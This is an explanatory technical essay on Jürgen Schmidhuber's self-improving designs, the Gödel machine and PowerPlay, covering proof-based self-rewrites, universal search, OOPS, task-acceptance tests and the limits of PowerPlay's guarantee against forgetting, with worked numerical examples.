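# PowerPlay and the Gödel machine: two designs for machines that improve themselves

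## The two designs and the ideas they rest on

PowerPlay and the Gödel machine are two designs for computer programs that improve themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, developed both at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Researchers call the general idea recursive self-improvement, in which a program makes a better version of itself, that version does the same, and so on. Schmidhuber wrote the improvement into the machine's rules, so that it starts with the machine's first step, whereas people usually picture an AI system that becomes good enough at programming to build its own successor.

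In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described the Gödel machine, a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a mathematical proof that a particular change to the machine's own code would raise its expected utility, a score for how well the machine's future is expected to go. When the searcher finds such a proof, and only then, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

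PowerPlay followed in 2011. As Schmidhuber (2011) describes it in *POWERPLAY*, it starts with a solver (the program or neural network that does the tasks) and an empty list of tasks. It then searches for a pair made up of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts the first pair for which the old solver fails the new task but the changed solver can do it, along with every task accepted before. The new task joins the list and the search starts again. Schmidhuber's model is the infant who moves its fingers to see what happens and loses interest once it knows. Nobody has to supply the tasks, although a user may insert some.

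PowerPlay aims to gain abilities it lacks, while the Gödel machine aims to raise whatever utility its designer specified and improves itself only where that helps. Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with a world where all reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in that world may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, because the software takes time to run and brings no reward. PowerPlay would get no credit for repeating the action unless it used less time or memory, because its solver could already do the task. However, PowerPlay may accumulate skills that are no use to anyone. Schmidhuber concedes that one can always devise outside tasks for which the self-made skills don't help, or even slow the search down.

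What do these designs show about how to build an open-ended drive to self-improve, with no final task, and how much of either design has ever run? In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a few years after he proposed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber wrote that practical implementations "do not yet exist". The obstacle remains, and Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a report for *Der Spiegel*, attributes it to how hard it is to construct the proofs the machine needs. Some recent systems use Gödel's name but don't require a proof. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), with Schmidhuber among its authors, which works with coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running code) and judges them by benchmark tests. PowerPlay has been tested in experiments, with neural networks as the solvers.

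### Solvers as strings of bits

Both designs treat a program as data. On a computer, a program is a finite string of zeros and ones. What a neural network does depends on its wiring and its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and these can also be written in a fixed order as a string of bits. Changing the solver then means replacing one string with another, and searching for a better solver means trying different strings. There are about a thousand strings of 10 bits and more than $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so the order in which the search tries them matters a great deal.

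Schmidhuber assumes that the string runs on a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An ordinary PC is universal apart from its finite memory. The designer decides which strings count as solvers: all programs, only those that obey the grammar of a language such as LISP or Java, or only the weights of one network with fixed wiring. A narrower choice makes the search easier but limits what the solver can become.

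PowerPlay's tasks are also strings. Each consists of an identifier that the solver can read and a computable check of whether the solver solved the problem, often with limits on time and size. The Gödel machine stores its program as part of its state, where one part of the program can read and overwrite another.

### Utility functions and proofs

The utility function is the formula that tells a Gödel machine which futures are better. Schmidhuber gives this as a typical one:

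$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state and $Env$ is the state of the world around it. The reward $r(\tau)$ is a number that the machine receives at time step $\tau$, and the sum runs from the present moment to $T$, the end of the machine's life. $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value, the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Those probabilities come from $\mu$, a description of how the world reacts to what the machine does. The designer doesn't need to know $\mu$, only a set of candidates that contains it.

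Ordinary problems can be set up this way. To make the machine look for a short round trip through a network of points, the designer can give it a single reward at time $T$, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far. To make it settle a mathematical conjecture quickly, the designer can give it a reward of $1/t$, where $t$ is the time it took to produce and verify a proof. A cautious designer could score the worst case instead of the average. Time spent computing counts too, so slow computation can reduce utility.

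To prove anything about $u$, the machine needs a formal system, which consists of axioms and inference rules. Axioms are statements taken as given, and inference rules produce new statements from old ones. For example, one common rule produces "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is mechanical and fast, but finding one can be very hard.

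Many of a Gödel machine's axioms concern the machine itself. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, if the counter that holds the current instruction's address is at $n$ and there is no signal to jump elsewhere, it will be at $n+1$ one step later. In another, total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Other axioms specify the utility function, the initial program and whatever the designer knows about the environment. With these axioms, "running this change now leads to higher utility" becomes a formula that the proof searcher can try to derive. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a theoretical paper on when automated self-improvement can come with guarantees, classes this design as a "proof-carrying gate", which accepts a change only if it comes with a proof.

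The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about its own proofs. He used this to show that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore cannot make any improvement whose value does not follow from its axioms. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who argues that humans cannot do much either when there is no proof. His argument seems too hasty, because programmers adopt changes every day that did well in tests, without proof that they are improvements.

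### What the O() notation hides

Schmidhuber calls the initial proof searcher "optimal" in a narrow technical sense. Computer scientists compare methods by how their running time grows with the size $n$ of the problem. They write $f(n) = O(g(n))$ if there are positive constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that $f(n) \leq c \cdot g(n)$ for all $n > n_0$. The constant $c$ can be arbitrarily large, so a method that takes $3n^2$ steps and one that takes $10^{1000} n^2$ steps are both $O(n^2)$, although no physical computer could finish the slower one even for $n = 1$.

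The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proved that Hsearch, his general problem solver, is as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the given problem, apart from a factor barely above 1 and an added constant. The constant covers the time spent looking for proofs. It may be enormous, and on practical problems it can account for nearly all of the running time.

Schmidhuber's two designs address this differently. A Gödel machine's utility function can count every step, so a rewrite that only shrinks a constant is worth making if the machine can prove the gain. PowerPlay looks for whatever its own search method can find soonest on the available hardware, instead of aiming for optimality in the limit, so constants matter there too.

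### Universal search

Both designs need a way to search through programs without knowing which will work or how long each will run. Trying them one after another doesn't work, because the first may never stop. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published universal search, which avoids this problem by running all the candidates in parallel and giving each a share of the time. The designer sets the shares beforehand by assigning a probability $P(p)$, called the search bias, to each program $p$. A common choice is $P(p) = 2^{-L(p)}$, where $L(p)$ is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves the share.

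In this example, programs A, B and C have the codes 0, 10 and 110. Their lengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 (the remaining eighth belongs to longer programs, which the example ignores). A never stops, B stops after 12 steps with a wrong answer, and C stops after 5 steps with the right one. In the version of the search that Schmidhuber uses for the Gödel machine, phase $i$ has a budget of $2^i$ steps. Each phase runs each program from the start for its share of the budget, but skips programs whose share is less than one step.

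| Phase | A (1/2) | B (1/4) | C (1/8) | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 32 | 12, wrong answer | 5, right answer | 49 |

The search finds the answer after 102 steps, where C alone would have needed 5. Running the three programs in parallel at these speeds would have taken 40 steps (5 divided by 1/8), and the restarts add the other 62. In general, if the right program takes $f$ steps, the phased search takes fewer than $4f/P(p)$. The factor $1/P(p)$ does not grow with the size of the problem, so O() notation omits it and the method counts as optimal. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) restates the result for today's AI agents. The universal solver needs at most $2^{\ell(A)}$ times as long as the best special-purpose solver $A$, where $\ell(A)$ is the length of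 $A$.

That factor is 8 for a 3-bit program and above $10^{1000}$ for a program of 3,400 bits, or about 425 characters of text. Schmidhuber attributes a slowdown of that order to universal search. The solution is a better search bias. If programs that resemble past successes get a larger share of the time, the search may find a long but familiar program early.

Universal search also assumes that the searcher can check an answer quickly. It can't directly search for the best way to behave over a lifetime, because testing one candidate would take the whole lifetime. Proofs are quick to check, even when they are about the distant future, so the Gödel machine applies universal search to proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. PowerPlay can apply it to programs that each propose a task and a change to the solver, then try to show that the pair is acceptable.

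### From a diploma thesis to PowerPlay

The idea of self-improving machines is older than either design. Schmidhuber (2017) credits I. J. Good with informal remarks on it in 1965 and dates his own concrete algorithms from 1987, the year of his diploma thesis in Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). The thesis starts from the premise that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. One proposal was to apply genetic programming, which evolves programs by variation and selection, to itself, so as to evolve better ways of evolving programs. According to the abstract, the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers of the time were far too weak.

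*Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020), Schmidhuber's account of his own career, describes two lines of work that led on from there. One was about curiosity. In a 1990 system, one neural network predicted what the environment would do next, and a second network chose the actions and earned reward whenever the prediction was wrong. This rewarded the second network for seeking out whatever the first had yet to learn. By 1997 he had two programs that proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results. Neither system was guaranteed to keep the skills it had already learned.

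The other line of work was about changing the learning algorithm itself. From 1994 Schmidhuber built learners that modified their own code and undid any modification that had not been followed by faster reward intake. This worked in experiments, but past evidence could not show that a change was the best one available, which he gives as his motive for the Gödel machine of 2003. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) of 2002 extends universal search from single problems to a series of them by reusing earlier solutions (journal version in Schmidhuber, 2004, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*). The Gödel machine can use OOPS to search for proofs.

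PowerPlay, in 2011, drew on both lines of work. The idea of a system inventing its own tasks comes from the curiosity systems, and OOPS is one of the search methods that can find those tasks. The guarantee against forgetting was new. The strict version of PowerPlay adds a task to the repertoire only if the solver can learn it without losing a skill it already has.

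## PowerPlay's test for accepting a new problem

PowerPlay works in rounds. Round $i$ starts with the solver $s_{i-1}$ and the repertoire $T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}$, and ends with a new task, $T_i$, and a changed solver, $s_i$. Schmidhuber gives two main versions of the rule for accepting the new task and solver. Variant I rejects any change that makes the solver fail an old task. Variant II compares the drawbacks of a change with its benefits, so it accepts some losses.

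### One round of Variant I

In each round a search algorithm produces candidate programs, favouring short and fast ones, and gives each a limited amount of time. A candidate program $p$ has three jobs, which it can do in any order:

1. Task invention: $p$ computes a task $T$.
2. Solver modification: $p$ computes a new solver $q$ by changing $s_{i-1}$.
3. Correctness demonstration: $p$ tries to show that $s_{i-1}$ cannot solve $T$, that $q$ can solve $T$, and that $q$ can still solve every task in the repertoire.

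If the demonstration fails or the time runs out, the search moves on to another candidate. If it succeeds, $T$ becomes $T_i$, $q$ becomes $s_i$, and the next round begins. Each candidate decides how to divide its time among the three jobs, so one that spends too long on an elaborate task may have no time left to show that $q$ retains the old skills.

Suppose the solver is a neural network that steers a robot arm, and its repertoire consists of touching a red block and touching a blue block. A candidate pairs a new task, touching a green block, with a change to three of the network's weights. PowerPlay accepts the pair if the old network misses the green block and the new one touches all three. If the new network touches the green block but now misses the blue one, PowerPlay rejects the pair. It also rejects the pair if what the old network learned from the red and blue blocks already lets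 it touch the green one.

The test is a pass-or-fail check inside a search, unlike the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a learner receives numbers in response to its actions and gradually changes its behavior to collect a larger total. In Variant I, passing the test ends the round, and a candidate gets no extra credit for an especially useful task or for passing by a wide margin. If two candidates would both pass, PowerPlay takes whichever the search reaches first, even if the other would have taught the solver far more.

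Schmidhuber lists this "binary criterion" among PowerPlay's apparent drawbacks. In his earlier theory of creativity, an agent measures how much it has learned, receives that amount as reward, and tries to maximize its expected future learning progress. PowerPlay doesn't look ahead in this way. Its tasks can involve rewards, such as a negative number whenever the robot arm bumps into something, but these only help decide whether the solver has done the task.

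A task's subject also has no effect on whether it passes the test. At the start, a task such as copying part of the input to the output can pass, because the solver can't do it yet. Once the solver can copy inputs in general, further copying tasks fail.

### Why doing an old task faster counts as new

For problems in which the solver acts in an environment, Schmidhuber defines a task as four items:

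$$T_i = (I_i, J_i, t_i, n_i)$$

The input $I_i$ identifies the task to the solver $s_i$, and the program $J_i$ checks whether the solver reached the goal. The solver may take at most $t_i$ time steps, and its length in bits, $L(s_i)$, must be less than $n_i$.

While the solver works on the task, the system records a trace of the solver's observation, reward, internal state and action at every step. At the end, $J_i$ runs on the trace to determine whether the solver succeeded. For the robot arm, $J_i$ could check that the last observation shows the arm at its target and that no reward was negative, meaning that the arm didn't hit anything.

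Recognition tasks are simpler. A target output $O_i$ replaces $J_i$, and the solver must produce it exactly. The input can combine an image's address with a query, so one image can serve for several tasks. In Schmidhuber's example, the solver might learn to output 1 for the query 1001 if the image contains a black pixel, and for the query 0111 if it shows a cow.

The time limit makes it possible to check that the old solver fails. Without one, $p$ would have to show that the old solver never solves the task, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. With a limit of 100 steps, $p$ can run the old solver for 100 steps and look at the result. For systems that can acquire extra processors while running, Schmidhuber proposes measuring the limit with a physical clock.

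Because the limits are part of the task, the same problem with a tighter limit is a different task. Suppose the solver completes the task $(I, J, 100, n)$ in 90 steps. The task $(I, J, 60, n)$ has the same input and goal, but the old solver fails it. A change that lets the solver finish in 55 steps passes the test, provided that it leaves the rest of the repertoire intact. Schmidhuber calls such a gain a "wow-effect". If the old solver had needed only 50 steps, the task with the tighter limit would not have been valid, because the solver could already do it. The designer can also require a minimum saving $\epsilon$, so that $t_i < t_k - \epsilon$ for an old task $T_k$. Otherwise PowerPlay could spend many rounds saving one step at a time.

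Once PowerPlay accepts a tighter limit, all later solvers have to meet it. Taken literally, the definition applies the size limit $n_i$ to the whole solver, so if PowerPlay accepts a task with a limit of 1,000 bits, every later solver must stay below 1,000 bits to pass that task again. One overly tight size limit could therefore prevent the solver from ever growing.

### Checking the old skills

The most direct way to check the old skills is to run the new solver on the whole repertoire. If there are 1,000 tasks and each takes 100 steps, this takes 100,000 steps for every candidate that passes them all, and the total grows with each round. Schmidhuber expects the correctness demonstration to be the most time-consuming of the three jobs, and he describes several ways to make it faster.

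The most general kind of demonstration is a proof. As in a Gödel machine, the designer supplies axioms about how the program runs, and $p$ searches for a proof that the new solver does all the tasks and the old one does not. Such a proof may take much less time than running every task. Schmidhuber puts the axioms in read-only storage. Otherwise $p$, which carries out the demonstration itself, could edit them and prove anything.

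A more practical method keeps track of which parts of the solver each task uses. For a neural network the parts are the weights, and for ordinary software they can be single bits. For each part $k$, PowerPlay keeps a list $L^k$ of the tasks whose current solutions use that part. Suppose task A uses weights 1 and 2, task B uses weights 2 and 3, and task C uses only weight 4. If a candidate changes weight 3, PowerPlay only has to retest B, because $L^3$ contains no other task. This is safe for a deterministic solver, because a computation that never uses weight 3 gives the same result whatever that weight's value. PowerPlay updates the lists after each round, because a task's solution may now use different parts.

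Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, used this bookkeeping with neural networks. It also influences what the system learns, because checking time counts against the candidate's time limit, so a change that affects few old tasks is more likely to finish in time. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012), Schmidhuber's report on one of the kinds of network in those experiments, describes "divide and conquer strategies" as a natural by-product, with different parts of the network serving different groups of tasks.

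PowerPlay can also freeze old code. In this version a candidate may add components to the solver but may not change any that an earlier task uses. Schmidhuber's simplest example gives each task its number as its input, and the input $i$ automatically starts subprogram $i$. The new subprogram may read and call the older ones. It runs until it stops with an acceptable output that none of the earlier tasks produced, and this output becomes the goal of the new task. The earlier tasks don't need to be retested, because their subprograms are unchanged. But the solver doesn't generalize from one task to the next. The input 57 always starts subprogram 57, even if subprogram 12 would have solved the task.

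A version based on OOPS, Schmidhuber's earlier method for solving a series of problems, avoids this for half of its search time. In that half, it runs the existing solver on the new task and adds code only when the running program requests it, so the old tasks remain solvable without a retest. In the other half, it tries a new subprogram that may call old code. This subprogram has to solve the new task and all the old ones, so it must be tested on the full repertoire.

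### What "cannot forget" means

Schmidhuber writes that PowerPlay "cannot forget previously learned skills". The strength of this guarantee depends on the environment. If the environment is a deterministic simulation, the system can store the simulation's state as part of the solver's own state, restart the task from that point and check whether the new solver succeeds. A robot in the real world can't repeat a task this way, because it usually sees only part of its surroundings, and they may have changed since it learned the skill.

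In that case the correctness demonstration feeds the new solver the inputs from the stored trace, recorded when the task was first solved, and checks that the solver produces the same sequence of actions. This needs no contact with the environment and often uses fewer resources than a real attempt. For a robot that has learned to pick up a cup, passing means that it would send the same commands to its motors if its camera delivered the same images again. The robot could pass and still fail to pick up the cup, for example if someone has moved the table or its joints have worn down.

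Schmidhuber deals with this by defining the same goal in a changed environment as a different task, even if the only change is noise in the inputs. Srivastava and colleagues explain that this is because the system generally can't know what is noise. They expect PowerPlay to find, over time, a compact solver that handles all the noisy versions it has seen. Until then the repertoire may contain many near-copies of what a person would call one skill.

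Replay can also be too strict. A solver that finds a shorter route to the same goal produces different actions, so it fails the check even though it might do better in practice. Schmidhuber accepts this because a single success doesn't show whether the new route was better or just lucky.

The guarantee has another gap, which exists in deterministic environments too. It covers only the repertoire, but a solver can usually do many things that PowerPlay never tested, because what it has learned generalizes. A change could destroy several of these untested abilities while adding one task to the repertoire. PowerPlay could later accept one of the lost abilities as a new task, since by then the current solver fails it. The full range of things the solver can do may therefore sometimes shrink, even though the repertoire always grows.

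*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) uses the stored traces less strictly. A copy of one large network learns a new skill by trial and error and may forget old skills in the process. The main network then trains on the traces of the new skill and of those old skills "still considered worth memorizing", so somebody or something has to decide which skills to keep. It trains by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. This tends to bring the network close to the recorded behavior but does not guarantee a match, whereas Variant I would reject a solver that fails even one replay.

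### Variant II and the price of forgetting

Variant I can refuse a very good change because of a trivial loss. If the solver learns ten useful things at once but now takes 101 steps on an old task with a limit of 100, the change fails. One remedy that Schmidhuber suggests is to let some old tasks become slower as long as the sum of the running times doesn't increase. Tasks set by a user are exempt and keep their limits. Variant II goes further. It removes the time and size limits from the task, which leaves only $(I_i, J_i)$, and charges for time and size in a cost function. Schmidhuber's example is:

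$$Cost(s, TSET) = L(s) + \alpha \sum_{T \in TSET} \left[t'_s(T) - r(T)\right]$$

Here $TSET$ is a set of tasks and $L(s)$ is again the length of the solver. The time $t'_s(T)$ is the number of steps the solver needs for task $T$, or a fixed maximum $t_{max}$ if it can't do the task. The reward $r(T)$ is a constant, $r_{new}$, for tasks the system invented, while users choose the reward for tasks they set. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of time relative to length. Schmidhuber recommends making $r_{new}$ larger than $t_{max}$, so that every self-made task the solver can do lowers the cost.

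PowerPlay computes the cost of both the old and the new solver on all earlier tasks plus the new one. It accepts the change if the new solver's cost is lower by more than $\epsilon$. This is still a pass-or-fail test, despite the word "reward". The search stops at the first change that passes, even if another would lower the cost more.

For example, let $\alpha = 1$, $t_{max} = 100$ and $r_{new} = 120$, and assume that a solver receives $r$ only for tasks it can do. Schmidhuber doesn't state this last assumption, but it is necessary for the formula to work. If solvers also received $r$ for failed tasks, it would be the same for both solvers and would cancel when PowerPlay subtracts one cost from the other, so $r_{new}$ would have no effect.

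The old solver has length 50. It does task 1 in 10 steps and task 2 in 20, and it fails the new task 3. Two candidate solvers could replace it:

| Solver | Length | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 10 − 120 = −110 | 20 − 120 = −100 | fails: 100 | −60 |
| Candidate A | 60 | 12 − 120 = −108 | 20 − 120 = −100 | 30 − 120 = −90 | −238 |
| Candidate B | 10 | fails: 100 | 20 − 120 = −100 | 30 − 120 = −90 | −80 |

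Candidate A saves 178 and passes easily, although it is longer than the old solver and slightly slower on task 1. Under Variant I, it would fail if task 1 had a limit of 10 steps. Candidate B can no longer solve task 1, but it still saves 20, so PowerPlay accepts it for any $\epsilon$ below 20. If the search reaches B before A, B becomes the new solver.

B passes because it is short. Losing task 1 adds 210 to the cost and gaining task 3 takes off 190, so the exchange is a net loss of 20, but the 40 bits that B saves more than make up for it. A designer who dislikes this result could raise $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$ the loss from the exchange doubles to 40, which cancels the saving, and B fails. Raising $r_{new}$ would not help, because the old solver and B can each do two tasks and would receive the same total reward. A user who had set task 1 and given it a reward of 200 would have protected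 it, since losing it would then add another 80 to the cost.

Schmidhuber says Variant II allows some forgetting "provided the average performance on previously solved tasks does not decrease". His formula is looser, because it includes the new task in the comparison, so a gain there can offset losses on earlier tasks. On tasks 1 and 2 alone, the old solver has a cost of −160 and B has a cost of 10, so B performs much worse on the previously solved tasks but still passes.

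Variant II leaves each individual skill at risk, but it guarantees that the number of skills grows in the long run. Both solvers are scored on the same list of tasks, so subtracting $t_{max}$ for every task on the list from both costs leaves the comparison unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, what remains is the solver's length plus $t - r_{new} - t_{max}$ for each task it can do, where $t$ is the time it takes. This total must fall by more than $\epsilon$ in every round. The length can't go below zero, and with the numbers above no self-made task can lower the total by more than 220, so the total can keep falling only if the solver can do more and more tasks. With $\epsilon = 10$, that means a net gain of at least one task for every 22 rounds or so.

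Schmidhuber also suggests making valuable parts of the solver harder to forget. He measures the value of component $k$ by summing $-Cost(s_i, T_{\leq i})$ over the tasks on its list $L^k$, where $T_{\leq i}$ is the set of all tasks so far. As written, every term in this sum is the same, so the value is the number of tasks that use the component times the negative of the total cost. In candidate A, a weight that all three tasks use would be worth 714, and one that only a single task uses would be worth 238. The measure makes sense only while the total cost is negative. A long solver that can do only a few tasks may have a positive cost, and then the most widely used components would get the lowest values.

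### When the check relies on probabilities

Replaying a trace does not test whether a skill still works in the world. Schmidhuber describes a less strict version of PowerPlay that tries to test this. The solver makes a fixed number of real attempts at each task, and PowerPlay uses the results to estimate the two costs in Variant II. This works only if the designer can make reasonable assumptions about how random the environment is and whether the attempts are repeatable. If the environment changes between the old solver's attempts and the new solver's, their results may differ because of that change and not because one solver is better.

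He also suggests accepting a new task without proof that nothing was lost, if the system can show that the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below some threshold. But small risks add up over many rounds. If each change carried an independent 1% risk of losing something, the chance of at least one loss over 100 changes would be about 63%. An open-ended system would need a very low threshold, or one that falls as the repertoire grows.

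### The comparison with Gödel's theories

Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay to a sequence of formal systems that follows from Gödel's 1931 theorem. A mathematician can take a true statement that a system cannot prove and add it to the axioms. The resulting system is stronger and still proves everything the old one did. It also has a true statement that it cannot prove, so the process can continue. Schmidhuber says that PowerPlay does something similar "in a sense". He treats its solver as a procedure for proving theorems, with each task as a theorem. PowerPlay changes the solver so that it can prove a theorem it previously could not, while still proving the earlier ones within their time limits.

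In Variant I, PowerPlay's sequence of solvers resembles Gödel's sequence of axiom systems, because each solver can do everything in the repertoire of the one before it and at least one thing more. The resemblance fails in Variant II, where a solver may lose old tasks. Even in Variant I, preserving old skills takes work that preserving old theorems does not. Adding an axiom can never make an old theorem unprovable, since every old proof is still valid, but changing a weight in a neural network can ruin any skill that depends on it. This is why PowerPlay needs a correctness demonstration. The version that freezes old code comes closest to Gödel's sequence, because it only adds to what is already there.

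The old system and the old solver also fail for different reasons. Gödel's statement has no proof of any length in the old system, while PowerPlay's solver may fail a task only because it needs 70 steps and the limit is 60. Gödel also gave a method for writing down the next unprovable statement, whereas PowerPlay has to search for its next task. A mathematician can add an axiom by assuming it, but PowerPlay has to produce a solver that does the new task.

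Finally, PowerPlay on a real computer can accept only a limited number of changes, whereas Gödel's sequence has no last member. A solver stored in exactly 10 bits can take only 1,024 forms. Under Variant I it can never return to a form it has left, because the old form fails a task that every later solver must be able to do. After at most 1,023 changes, PowerPlay would run out of solvers and the next round would never end. For a solver with millions of bits, the limit is too large to matter in practice, and the search is likely to become too slow long before PowerPlay reaches it.

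## How PowerPlay searches, and why its problems get harder

Because PowerPlay accepts the first pair that passes its test, what the system learns depends largely on the order of the search. Schmidhuber allows for several search methods. The one he describes in most detail uses OOPS, his method for solving problems one after another.

### The order of the search

At the start of each round, the system sets a time limit, $t_{lim}$, to 1. It then doubles the limit and lists every candidate program $p$ for which $P(p) \cdot t_{lim}$ is at least 1, where $P(p)$ is the search bias. Each candidate gets $P(p) \cdot t_{lim}$ steps to produce a pair that passes the test. When a candidate fails, the system undoes the candidate's changes to memory, which takes no longer than running it did. If every candidate on the list fails, the system doubles the limit again.

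With $P(p) = 2^{-L(p)}$, adding one bit to a candidate's length delays it as much as doubling its running time. A 20-bit candidate that needs 1,000 steps gets only 512 when the limit is $2^{29}$, so it fails. At $2^{30}$ it gets 1,024 steps and passes. A 30-bit candidate that needs only 100 steps gets a single step at $2^{30}$ and can't pass until the limit reaches $2^{37}$, when it gets 128. The search therefore finds the shorter candidate first, although that candidate takes ten times as long to run.

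The order is only approximate. A 23-bit candidate that needs 100 steps would also pass at $2^{30}$, and Schmidhuber's algorithm doesn't specify which candidate on a list goes first.

The PowerPlay paper's subtitle describes a search for the "simplest still unsolvable problem". In this version, the simplest problem is the one that takes the least effort to invent, solve and check, where effort combines the candidate's length and its running time. For example, the 20-bit candidate might use 300 steps to invent the task and change the solver, 200 to run the old and new solvers on that task, and 500 to retest five old tasks that use the weights it changed. If 1,000 old tasks used those weights, the retests would take 100,000 steps, the candidate would not pass until $2^{37}$, and the same task would no longer count as simple. A task that looks trivial to a person can therefore come late if learning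 it changes weights that many old tasks use.

Earlier rounds also affect the order in which PowerPlay tries candidates. The system keeps each successful candidate in read-only storage, along with its task, solver and trace, and later candidates can copy and edit this material. If a routine takes 40 bits to write out but only 12 bits to fetch, fetching it makes a candidate 28 bits shorter, so the search reaches it about 270 million times sooner.

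Schmidhuber also suggests raising the probability of successful candidates after each round, on the assumption that future successes will resemble them. He had criticized this kind of rule in his earlier paper on OOPS because the size of the increase is arbitrary, and because making some programs more probable makes others less so, so solving one problem may slow the search for the next solution. OOPS stores earlier solutions without lowering the probability of any program that could already run.

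A simpler version of PowerPlay uses an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to the tasks and the network's weights and adjusts its own settings based on what has worked. In this version, the next task is whichever one the algorithm finds first, so "simplest" has no exact meaning.

### The evidence for OOPS

Used on its own, OOPS solves tasks that a person has set, in a fixed order. When a program solves the current task, OOPS freezes it, so later programs can call or copy it but can't change it. Schmidhuber calculates that, apart from hardware overhead, OOPS takes at most 8 times as long as an ideal search, which would give every program exactly its share of the time. Splitting the time between extensions of the latest successful program and fresh programs contributes a factor of 2 to this bound, as does each of two other steps, repeatedly doubling the time limit and undoing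 the effects of failed programs.

He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless, but a short recursive program (one that calls itself on a smaller version of the problem) can produce the moves for any number of disks.

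At first OOPS failed to get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then put 30 easier tasks in front of the puzzle, hoping they would teach the system something about recursion. Task $n$ was to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos. OOPS found a general program at the sixth task and solved all 30 in about 0.3 days. It then found a general Hanoi program when it reached three disks, and this program solved every version up to 30. All 60 tasks took four days. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, adds that the program would also work for more than 30 disks.

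The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three find the earlier program for ones and twos in storage and raise the probability of every instruction in it, which biases OOPS's search for the other seven toward those instructions. The other seven solve the puzzle, and they include instructions from the earlier program for defining a function and making it call itself. Schmidhuber estimates that raising these probabilities sped up the search "by a factor of 1000 or so", from several years to a few days.

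That figure was calculated, because nobody ran the search to the end without the easier tasks. The complete program had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$. The last seven instructions alone, without help from the earlier program, had a probability of $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$, about 2,000 times smaller. The estimate is reasonable because a program's expected search time is inversely proportional to its probability. But it covers only one instance of reuse, and the general program for ones and twos had gained nothing from the five solutions before it.

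Schmidhuber also helped OOPS considerably by raising the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful and by supplying instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of the pegs. The choice of instructions can matter more than the earlier tasks. If he had used hindsight to remove all instructions except the seven that solve the puzzle, their probability would have risen to $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 13,000 times that of the program OOPS found.

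The experiment shows that a system can use an old solution to find a new one much faster if the two have something in common. It doesn't show that a system can choose suitable practice tasks for itself, because a person who knew that the puzzle called for recursion chose the tasks in this experiment. PowerPlay has to choose its own tasks, and it does so based on how much computation they take.

### Could it invent trivial tasks forever?

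Schmidhuber himself raises an obvious objection. If the solver has plenty of unused storage, PowerPlay could keep expanding its repertoire just by storing arbitrary answers, each in its own part of that storage. One task might be to answer 7 to the input 1, the next to answer 4 to the input 2, and so on. The old solver fails each new task because it has no entry for that input. Adding the entry solves the task, and no old task needs retesting because none of them uses the new entry.

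He replies that real solvers have limited storage, so the system must eventually reuse code across tasks. He expects this to start well before the storage is full, because a task that reuses old code is often easier to find than one that needs new code. He adds that solvers also generalize, so they can do many easy tasks they have never tried, and those tasks fail the test. Doing old tasks with less time or storage also counts as a new task, so the system can make progress by compressing what it knows. A more compact solver tends to generalize better, which rules out more easy tasks.

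The argument that PowerPlay's problems get harder works best for a neural network of fixed size. Such a network gives some answer to every input, and adjusting a weight for one input usually affects its answers to others. It can't reserve separate weights for each task for long. Once it has learned a few tasks, it can solve many similar ones. The remaining tasks tend to require changes to weights that old tasks already use, and those changes are harder to find and slower to check. In one of their experiments with small networks, Srivastava and colleagues found that simple tasks came first and more complex ones later.

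A solver on an ordinary computer may take a long time to reach its storage limit. A gigabyte holds 8 billion bits, or 80 million entries of 100 bits each. Under Variant I, which rejects any loss, the system could never delete these entries. To make room it would have to compress them, and if the answers follow no pattern, no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them. In that case, the system would have filled its storage with trivia and might never finish another round. The version of PowerPlay that freezes old code can't compress anything, because it may only add to the solver, so it stops when its storage is full.

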